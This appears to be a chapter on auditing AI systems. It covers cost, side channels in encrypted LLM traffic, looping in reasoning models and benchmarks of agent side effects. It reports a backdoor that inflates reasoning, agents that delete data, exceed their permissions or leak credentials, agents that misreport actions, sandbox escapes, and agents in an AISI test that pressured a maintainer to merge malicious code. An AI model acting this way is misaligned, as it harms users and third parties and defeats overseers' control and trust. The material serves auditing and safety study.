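A change in token prices can reverse which of two systems is cheaper, even if neither system changes. Suppose one system reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, while another reads 2,000 and writes 3,000. If a written token costs twice as much as a read one, the first system costs as much as 12,000 read tokens and the second as much as 8,000, so the second is cheaper. If a written token costs five times as much, the totals are 15,000 and 17,000, so the first is cheaper. The two systems cost the same when a written token costs four times as much as a read one. *Think or Remember* (2026) derives a general formula for this break-even price from recorded runs.

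This matters most for agents, which read far more than they write. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), output made up about 3% of coding agents' tokens but at least half of the cost. The bill also depends on commercial decisions, so an auditor who wants to compare computation should ask for separate counts of new input, cached input and output.

### Why averages mislead

A model's cost varies between runs of the same question. Chen and colleagues ran AIME questions six times each on three models. On average, the longest run for a question used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case 9.7 times as many. A twofold difference between single runs of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ. The 25-fold gap on the lottery question is far too large to be explained by run-to-run variation, since repeated runs differed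 by at most 2.9 times for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 times for Gemini 3 Flash.

Averages can also hide rare, very expensive requests. Suppose system C uses 2,000 tokens for every request. System D uses 1,000 tokens for 999 requests out of 1,000, and 1,001,000 tokens for the remaining one. Both average 2,000 tokens:

0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 1,001,000 = 2,000.

Suppose each system runs on a server that can handle ten requests at once and generates 100 tokens per second for each. A request to C takes 20 seconds. A request to D usually takes 10 seconds, but a slow one takes about 2.8 hours. Ten slow requests at once would occupy the whole server, and everyone else would have to wait. That would rarely happen by chance on a lightly used server, but someone who knew which prompts caused slow requests could send ten of them on purpose.

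An auditor who sends 100 random requests has a 90% chance of finding no expensive ones, and D will then seem to cost half as much as C. It takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor should also ask for the highest costs in the provider's records and the share of requests that cost more than some limit.

A provider can protect the server by limiting the tokens per request. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, no request would take longer than 200 seconds. But a limit can turn a difference in token use into a difference in answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens first.

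Someone can also deliberately make a model use more computation. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) report that a tampered model can keep its accuracy while its reasoning grows severalfold. QwQ-32B, a public reasoning model, scored 88% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without tampering, but tampering raised its average output from 145 tokens to 424. Accuracy on GSM8K alone would not have revealed the change. On two other tests, tampering also raised accuracy, from 50% to 78% on one and from 58% to 86% on the other.

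### What can an eavesdropper learn?

Ordinary programs can leak secrets through the time they take, and language models can also leak them through the sizes of their messages. Many chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but hardly changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant.

If a service sends one token per message, "unfortunately" produces a message ten bytes longer than "yes". Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can record each message's size and the time between messages. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that in 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

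In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100%, on a measure where guessing gives about 50% and 100% is perfect. Packet sizes generally revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

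McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection rests on little data. For four of the 17, the share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the conversations on the topic instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would be enough to cause that drop. The experiment shows that encrypted traffic reveals a lot, but not that mass surveillance would make almost no mistakes.

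Providers have adopted two main fixes, padding and batching. Padding adds text of random length to each message. OpenAI introduced it after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, and Microsoft's Azure service followed. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced protections, according to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025). Batching sends several tokens in one message, which some providers already did, probably for other reasons.

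Neither fix removes the signal completely. Padding lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini on Azure from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score for OpenAI's version of the model from 98.2% to 94.8%, although it removed most of the risk for most other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or also simulated a third fix, adding fake messages, which lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic.

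Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. The score of 92.9% does not rule this out, because nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about the target topic. When a topic is rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than correct ones. In the main experiment, for a model with a score of 93.4%, only 2.3% of alarms were projected to be correct when the classifier found a tenth of the target conversations. At a stricter setting that found a twentieth, all alarms were still projected to be correct, so Microsoft's conclusion is reasonable but not certain.

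*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching had made the 2024 method of reconstructing text ineffective by August 2026, but that a newer method, from *NetEcho* (2025), can still recover text in fields with a specialised vocabulary, such as medicine and law.

Traffic can also reveal which model is running. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and identified which of six kinds of request was made with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They ran small public models on their own server, so the results may not carry over to commercial services with changing loads and padded messages. If they do carry over, an auditor could use the same method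 to look for signs that a provider had secretly substituted another model.

Speculative decoding closely resembles the compiler optimisations that preserve a program's results but expose its secrets. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The standard form speeds up generation without changing the distribution of answers, but correct guesses produce bursts of tokens, so the network traffic depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an experiment in which an eavesdropper tried to tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent. With little randomness in the replies, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of the technique. With more randomness, it ranged from 24% to 99.6%, still far above the 2% expected from guessing. Two services could therefore give the same answers while only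 one revealed the user's question to an eavesdropper.

### Can customers check the hidden reasoning they pay for?

Providers charge for hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible output. Across the reasoning models in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens. A customer who counts the tokens in the visible reply can therefore typically check only about a twentieth of that cost.

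The waiting time is a rough check. At 100 tokens per second, the 11,749 reasoning tokens for the lottery question would take almost two minutes, so a reply after ten seconds would be suspicious. But the customer doesn't know how fast the hidden part ran or whether the provider generated several parts at once. A dishonest provider could also delay the reply.

Comparing bills won't reveal a 20% overcharge on one request, because bills normally vary by more than that between runs. The variation averages out over thousands of requests, but the customer still needs a reliable figure for comparison. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run an authentic copy with the same settings and compare the average lengths. For a closed model, someone has to inspect the provider's records.

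A provider can count tokens accurately and still charge for unnecessary work. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies services that have a model attempt a question several times and return the most common answer. An honest provider stops when the leading answer is clear enough, but a dishonest one can generate more attempts and charge for them. For example, if eight attempts are enough and the provider makes eleven of equal length, the bill for them rises by 37.5% and the answer probably doesn't change. An auditor therefore has to check when the provider should have stopped, as well as whether it generated the tokens it billed for.

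Chen and colleagues want providers to break down the cost of each request. This would help customers plan their spending, but they would still have to trust the provider's figures.

### Does a high cost suggest that something is wrong?

Unexplained computation is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose one deployed model in 1,000 has been tampered with in a way that triples its token use, and 2% of the others use three times the expected number of tokens for ordinary reasons. Among 1,000 models, about 21 will look suspicious, but only one will have been tampered with. Tripled token use therefore raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to about 5%.

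Cost and timing can differ for ordinary reasons that are easy to overlook. For example, many services let customers choose how much reasoning a model does. On OckBench, raising GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest setting increased its average output from 4,692 to 13,271 tokens, while accuracy rose only from 86% to 90%. An auditor should therefore compare systems on the same prompts with the same settings, and run each prompt several times. Extra tokens are more suspicious if they appear only on prompts that share some odd feature than if they appear on every prompt.

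A harmful action may need very few tokens, so a low cost isn't reassuring in itself. Most of system B's extra cost came from repeating the sum, and changing the date on the invoice would have added little. An auditor who looked into B's bill might have found the altered file by luck. If B had added up the invoices only once and then changed the date, its bill would have been almost the same as A's.

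## How can a system that usually answers fail to stop?

System B repeated the March sum dozens of times before it replied. If it had kept repeating the sum, the bookkeeper would never have received a total. Some AI systems that normally answer do get stuck like this on particular inputs, and common ways of scoring tests leave those runs out.

### How a run ends

A language model can produce a token that marks the end of its reply. The software around the model keeps requesting tokens until the model produces this end token or the reply reaches a length limit set by the provider or the customer.

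Nothing guarantees that the system will ever pick the end token. Suppose the end token has a probability of 1% at every step, while some other token has 30%. If the system samples its tokens, the run lasts 100 tokens on average, and the chance of it exceeding 2,000 is about two in a billion. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), the system always picks the most probable token, so it never picks the end token and the run continues until it reaches the cap.

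Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that each reply from the company's API includes a code for why the model stopped. There are separate codes for finishing naturally, reaching the token cap, and filling the context window, which is the most text the model can handle at once. Another code means that a series of tool calls on Anthropic's servers reached its limit, which is ten rounds by default. All of these count as successful responses, so a customer who monitors only errors won't notice that a reply is incomplete. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that a run can reach the cap during hidden reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no visible answer.

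A cap guarantees that the run ends, but not total correctness, which also requires a right answer. The consequences of reaching the cap depend on the surrounding software. Suppose a bank has a model check each transfer for fraud, and the model reaches its cap without a verdict. If the bank's software lets the transfer through, a thief could get past the check with a payment reference that makes the model loop. If the software holds the transfer instead, the same trick only causes a delay.

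### What the halting problem implies

No algorithm can solve the halting problem, but if a model's replies are capped at 32,000 tokens, an auditor can easily check whether it finishes its reply to a given prompt by running it up to the cap. If the model samples, the auditor can repeat the run to estimate how often it finishes.

Even without a cap, the halting problem doesn't apply to every model. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding, its arithmetic is exactly repeatable, and each new token depends only on the previous 100,000. There are finitely many sequences of 100,000 tokens, so the model must eventually either stop or return to an earlier sequence and repeat itself forever.

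An agent with unlimited storage and time can run any program. If a user asks it to run a program and report when it finishes, whether the agent ever replies may depend on whether the program ever stops. A time limit ensures that the agent stops, but it doesn't show whether the agent would eventually have answered. A run that reaches the limit might be stuck in a loop or one step from the answer.

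### Looping in distilled students

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine public reasoning models repeat themselves. It counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. (These are not looped language models, which reuse their layers.) The test used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with responses capped at 30,000 tokens.

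Every model looped under greedy decoding:

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student of QwQ-32B) | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B (student of QwQ-32B) | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
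| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Repeated runs at temperature 0 tend to be similar, so the 1,200 responses per model provide less evidence than 1,200 independent ones would. The gap between 30% and 4% is still large, even if each problem counts only once. The gap also doesn't depend much on the definition. When Pipis and colleagues required 60 repeats instead of 20, the rates were 27% for the smaller student and 3% for the teacher.

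Looping became less common as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings, but the students' responses remained considerably longer than the teacher's. Most models also looped more often on harder problems. At temperature 0, the smaller OpenThinker student looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest.

The student and teacher differ in accuracy as well as in whether they stop. The Phi-4 reasoning models come closer to a case where two systems give the same answers and differ only in stopping. They often found an answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Someone reading the whole text would find an answer, but software waiting for the run to finish would not receive one until the cap ended the run.

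### Why repeating can be the most probable step

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as often as its teacher. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap between the student's and teacher's rates of looping to errors in learning, and prove a proposition about how such errors can cause loops.

Suppose there are five kinds of situation, all equally common, and each requires a different next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.8 and restates the problem with probability 0.2. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. With *n* situations and a probability *p* of restating, its training loss is

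loss = −*p* × log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × Σᵢ log *qᵢ*,

where *q*₀ is the student's probability of restating and *qᵢ* its probability of taking the step that is right in situation *i*. The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's average behaviour across the situations:

*q*₀ = *p* = 0.2 and *qᵢ* = (1 − *p*)/*n* = 0.8/5 = 0.16.

Under greedy decoding, the teacher always takes the right step and the student always restates the problem. If restating leaves the student in the same situation, it restates the problem again, and the run never progresses. With *p* = 0.2, restating is the student's most likely step whenever it confuses more than four situations.

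Sampling breaks this loop without correcting the student's probabilities. If a wrong step returns the model to the same point, the student needs 1/0.16 = 6.25 attempts on average to take the right step, and the teacher needs 1/0.8 = 1.25. This would explain why students still write longer responses at high temperatures.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small transformer to navigate a graph with five branches. The training data usually moved towards the goal, but sometimes returned to the start. Choosing the right branch was hard to learn, while returning was easy. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. It often went back and forth between the start and the branching point until it ran out of tokens.

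A model can also loop when no step is hard for it. In another version of the task, the training examples followed randomly chosen branches and started again after a wrong one. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but the most probable branch was the same in 80% of consecutive visits, so under greedy decoding the model kept returning to the same wrong branches. It succeeded in 44% of cases with greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling.

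Even a model that rarely starts a loop may be unable to leave one, because repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in real models. On one AIME problem, the smaller OpenThinker student kept repeating that a two-letter word consists of its letters in alphabetical order. They cut its text off just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. But when they cut off the student's work on a second problem after it had repeated itself many times, the teacher also looped in all five continuations.

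### What a loop costs

Suppose a normal answer takes 8,000 tokens, the cap is 32,000, and every looping run continues to the cap. At the two looping rates, the average costs are:

student: 0.30 × 32,000 + 0.70 × 8,000 = 15,200 tokens

teacher: 0.04 × 32,000 + 0.96 × 8,000 = 8,960 tokens

The student uses 70% more tokens per question than the teacher, and almost two thirds of them go to runs that produce no answer. It uses about 21,700 tokens per finished answer, compared with about 9,300 for the teacher. A smaller model is usually cheaper per token, so the student could still cost less to run.

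Raising the cap to 64,000 tokens would increase the student's average to 24,800, and the stuck runs would still not finish. Lowering it would save money but cut off some long calculations that would have succeeded.

### The choice of test problems

An auditor who tests a model only on competition mathematics may see no loops. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke repetition, such as long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. QwQ-32B looped on none of the AIME 2025 problems in the main test but on 30% of LoopBench. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also looped on none of the AIME problems but on about 5% of LoopBench.

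Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it was distilled. The studies used different problems and decoding settings, and they may have measured partly different kinds of looping. Most of QwQ-32B's loops on LoopBench were repeated digits, which were common in every type of model. Loops of repeated statements were much more common in reasoning models than in others. One family in LoopBench did fit the earlier pattern, with looping rates of 62%, 56% and 50% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. But another distilled model, with 8 billion weights, had a rate of just 15%, so distillation alone doesn't predict a high rate.

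### Signs before the repetition starts

Before a model repeats its exact words, it often goes over the same ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues used a linear probe to detect this from the activations. The probe gives each sentence a score *xᵢ*, and a running total accumulates the scores that exceed a normal level *r*:

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *r*).

The method raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs.

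A 30% false-alarm rate is too high for stopping runs automatically. If 40 of 1,000 runs loop, a detector that catches 70% of them finds 28 but also flags 288 of the 960 normal runs, so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

A simple text check would prevent most of the wasted tokens anyway. If a model starts repeating a 30-token phrase after 8,000 tokens, a check using Pipis and colleagues' definition would detect the loop by about token 8,600, long before a cap of 32,000. An earlier warning would mainly be useful for rescuing the answer.

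Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, trained a classifier to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and persistent looping, based on how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own text. When the classifier detected either problem, they shifted the attention back towards its normal pattern. Across five models, the average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and average accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. The drop in loop rate ranged from 2.4 percentage points in one model to 16 in two others.

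Zhang and colleagues mostly used prompts designed to provoke loops, because spontaneous loops were rare and hard to collect. Their results are therefore better evidence about defending a service against deliberate attacks than about preventing accidental loops. Both methods also need white-box access.

### Agents that repeat actions

A cap on each reply doesn't limit how long an agent runs, because the software around the model can keep requesting new replies. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops of this kind. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, and none had a reliable limit covering the whole loop. One was in an NVIDIA template for virtual assistants. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

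Many agent frameworks offer limits, but developers can put them in the wrong place. For example, an agent may be limited to 20 steps per attempt while a second program restarts it whenever a checker rejects the result. The series of attempts may then never end, even though each attempt does. Hou and colleagues examined code, so their figures don't measure how often these loops fail to stop in practice. They also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

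*TIDE* (2026) measures that kind of repetition from agents' actions. Its loop ratio is the share of actions in which an agent immediately repeats a sequence that has just brought it back to the same state. For example, if an agent walks into a wall five times, the first attempt counts as exploration and the other four as looping, for a ratio of 80%. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, two models had almost the same success rate:

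| Model | Success rate | Loop ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 61% | 37.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 62% | 1.4% |

The success rates alone don't show this difference, although the two models may have succeeded on different grids. A low loop ratio in one environment is weak evidence of a low ratio in another. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Phi-4-reasoning had a loop ratio of 35.7%. The strongest models tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly looped in any of the five environments.

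An agent may repeat itself because a failed action leaves its surroundings unchanged, so its next input looks much like the last. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent had to open a mechanical puzzle box by moving its joints in the right order. It often repeated sequences of moves and used up its allowance before solving the puzzle. The agent repeated fewer sequences when its observations were noisier, perhaps because the noise varied its input, much as a higher temperature varies the output.

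*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cap on steps, a check for repeated calls with identical arguments, and a check for whether anything has changed. The repeated-call check can stop an agent that has good reason to ask every minute whether a download has finished. It can also miss an agent that rewords the same request each time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) therefore defines a loop by meaning, as one group of steps repeating the previous group's actions or intent without observable progress. A person or another language model then has to judge what counts as progress.

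Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, found repetition that exact matching would miss. Their program prompted a model for facts about ancient Babylon, then for facts about every person, place or thing named in the reply, and so on, stopping only when nothing new appeared. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten runs finished in about three hours. The researchers stopped the Italian, German and French runs, still unfinished, after 96 hours. The model kept producing slightly different names for the same things, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period", and the program treated each as new.

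The outcome also depended on the model. Two other models finished the English task in about an hour, while Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller model Teuken had not finished after 96 hours. Giordano and Razniewski can't rule out that the unfinished runs would have ended eventually. They also ran each language only once, so the results are weak evidence about the languages.

### How scoring hides unfinished runs

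An evaluator who drops every run that reaches the cap can make two very different systems look equal. Suppose the student and the teacher each answer 1,000 questions, with the looping rates from the AIME test and invented numbers of right answers:

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the cap | 300 | 40 |
| Runs that finished | 700 | 960 |
| Right answers | 560 | 768 |
| Accuracy among finished runs | 80% | 80% |
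| Accuracy among all runs | 56% | 77% |

Dropping unfinished runs can inflate the student's score even more, because most models loop more on hard questions. Counting those runs as wrong avoids this, but it groups wrong answers with missing ones, which may need different remedies. A wrong total could mislead the bookkeeper, while a missing one would delay the accounts.

Retrying also hides loops. If each attempt loops independently and the evaluator allows three, the student fails to finish only 0.3³ = 2.7% of questions. Its average token use rises to about 21,100 per question, compared with 9,300 for the teacher, but a report that includes only the final replies would omit the failed attempts and the tokens they used. Under greedy decoding, a retry is likely to loop again because the model picks nearly the same tokens.

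When a reply reaches the limit, Anthropic advises developers to raise the limit or have the model continue. That works for a long answer that needs more space. If the model is stuck in a loop, a higher limit allows more repetition, and continuing gives the model the repeated text as input again. The stop code is the same in both cases, so the developer has to check the text to tell them apart.

An evaluator can also miss loops by testing only at a high temperature, which many developers recommend for their reasoning models. The results then don't apply to a customer who sets the temperature to zero for more consistent answers. A high temperature doesn't prevent every loop either, since Duan and colleagues still found loops of repeated digits at a temperature of 1.

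## What can an AI agent change on the way to the same result?

An agent can stop on time with the right result and still have changed things that had nothing to do with its task. Suppose a developer asks two coding agents, E and F, to fix the way a website displays dates. Both succeed, and the test suite, a set of automatic checks on the program, passes in both cases. E edited one file. F made the same edit but also did three other things:

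- It changed a setting, so the site no longer limits failed login attempts.
- It deleted last week's database backup to free up disk space.
- It ran a command that wrote the database password into a log file.

The developer can run the test suite, read a log of F's actions, or compare the server's files before and after the run:

| What F did | Test suite | Log of actions | Comparison of files |
|---|---|---|---|
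| Fixed the dates | passes | the edit | the new code |
| Changed the login setting | passes | the edit | the old and new values |
| Deleted the backup | passes | the delete command | a missing file |
| Exposed the password | passes | the command, but perhaps not what it wrote | new lines containing the password |

The log and the comparison can each show things the other doesn't. If F had removed the login limit for an hour and then restored it, the files would match and only the log would show the change. The comparison also wouldn't show that someone had read a customer's file or sent it to someone else, since neither changes the file. But if F had deleted the backup by running a script called "tidy", the log might contain only the script's name, while the comparison would show that the file was missing. A comparison doesn't identify who made a change, and it covers only the places the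 developer thought to include.

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) describes a real case in which a program was supposed to report an error, but the code written to handle the error deleted a cache file first. The test checked only the error message, and only a separate check revealed that the file was gone.

### Benchmarks that look for damage

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) measures how often agents complete a task and cause damage in the same run. It uses 200 ordinary programming tasks, each with a test of whether the solution works. A language model changed the instructions slightly and wrote a second test for one particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent has to append one file's text to another, and the changed instructions say that running the script twice must not append the text twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying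 the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

The researchers kept a changed task only if an agent had completed it and caused the damage. This gave 1,046 candidates, from which they selected 150. They then tested four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark:

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 26.7% |
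| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 35.6% |
| Average | 95.1% | 37.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks and had the lowest rate of completion without damage. The benchmark contains only tasks on which other agents had already caused damage, so these rates don't represent everyday use. People who reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks judged only 84% of them valid. If that share holds for the whole benchmark, and every invalid task counted as damage, about half of the valid tasks would still have ended in both success and damage. The tests inspect only the final state, so they miss any change that an agent later reversed.

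In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked both the agents' commands and the changes in their workspace for harm. They ran 13 models on 716 tasks, applied fixed rules, and had a language model look for harm that the rules missed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate, at about 47% of tasks. It completed 31% safely, justifiably refused another 8%, and failed or refused without good reason in the rest.

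In 186 of SABER's tasks, nobody was trying to mislead the agent, but it could choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to fix one table. Excluding harmless failures and needless refusals, 68.3% of runs on these tasks contained a violation. The rate was only slightly higher, at 70.1%, when the workspace contained malicious instructions, and highest, at 82.5%, when files in the workspace warned against what the user had asked for. SABER also counts unsafe recommendations as violations, so some of these violations may not have changed anything.

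### One model in different products

An agent's side effects depend on the software around the model as well as on the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four agent products on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. They call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved very differently in the four products:

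| Product | Overeager runs with Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed by the product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 74.8% |

A buyer who looked only at task completion would see four similar products. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference between them mainly to permissions, since OpenHands asks before continuing and the others let the agent do more by default.

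The wording of a request also affects how often an agent oversteps. In 76 scenarios, one study compared prompts that explained what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical prompts that didn't. Without the explanation, the share of overeager runs for one model in Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1%. In the full benchmark, which also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for that model was only 2.6 percentage points. An auditor whose test prompts list everything off limits may still underestimate how often an agent oversteps when ordinary users don't state the limits.

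*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies whether an instruction makes clear what to do, which object to do it to and how far the change should reach, and finds that agents consistently overstep when instructions are vague. *SNARE* (2026) searches for scenarios likely to provoke overeager behaviour, and 19.51% of its harmless tasks provoked it. In one of these tasks, four combinations of agent and model all leaked a company's credentials while moving data from an old database to a new one.

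Measurement errors also affect these rates. When people rechecked 50 of the runs in *Overeager Coding Agents*, they disagreed with about a quarter of the rules' positive verdicts but found no overeager run that the rules had missed. The disagreements were all in one category of scenario.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared files to find any that the agent had created, edited or deleted without being asked, and used a language model to check the logs for unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing extra packages. On tasks that involved writing code, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow the instructions in 1% of cases but changed the environment unnecessarily in 9.8%.

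### Success without following the rules

Other benchmarks give the agent explicit rules and check whether it breaks any on the way to the result. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) introduced "completion under policy", the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), agents completed 24.3% of the web tasks in ST-WebAgentBench but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% with one rule in force to 7.1% with five or more.

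*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a task completed through a violation a "corrupt success". The study used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A language model read each full conversation, and a success still counted only if the agent followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

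| Model | Shop: success | Shop: success passing all checks | Airline: success | Airline: success passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral had a higher plain success rate than Kimi on the shop tasks, but a lower one once the checks were applied. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested, so it might have favoured its own conversations. Cao and colleagues therefore read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. This shows that most reported violations were real, but it doesn't measure how many the judge missed.

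Corrupt success includes more than side effects. Mistral often gave customers invented prices or flight details. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to do something after the customer had agreed and then didn't do it. The promised action is missing from the log, and an auditor can notice this only by comparing the log with the conversation.

### What developers report

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate an agent. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model is less likely to leave the sandbox in controlled tests.

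Such tests cover only one kind of overstepping, since an agent could delete a backup without ever leaving its sandbox.

Some sandbox violations don't change anything. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the earlier Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident rated low severity. Comparing those files before and after would not have revealed the violation.

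OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on browsing and office work in realistic environments and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data, making unauthorised transactions or using more access than a task needs. In September, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions, so anyone comparing Astra with another model has to check that both were tested on the same version.

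### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and pressured its maintainer to approve it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

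Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI first detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI then investigated 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. It traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't establish which model is more prone to such actions without the number of runs for each.

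Checking only whether an agent solved its challenge would have revealed none of this. Comparing AISI's own files before and after wouldn't have been enough either, because the project and its maintainer were outside AISI's systems.

Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards and given the agents internet access, without explicitly telling them what they were not allowed to do online. These conditions were unusually permissive, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary use. AISI ended the tests after discovering the activity.

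### Measuring side effects with a formula

Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to define side effects in a way that would work for any task. They wanted to subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward, so that the agent would learn to avoid unnecessary changes without a list of forbidden ones.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world. If *s* is the current state and *b* is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

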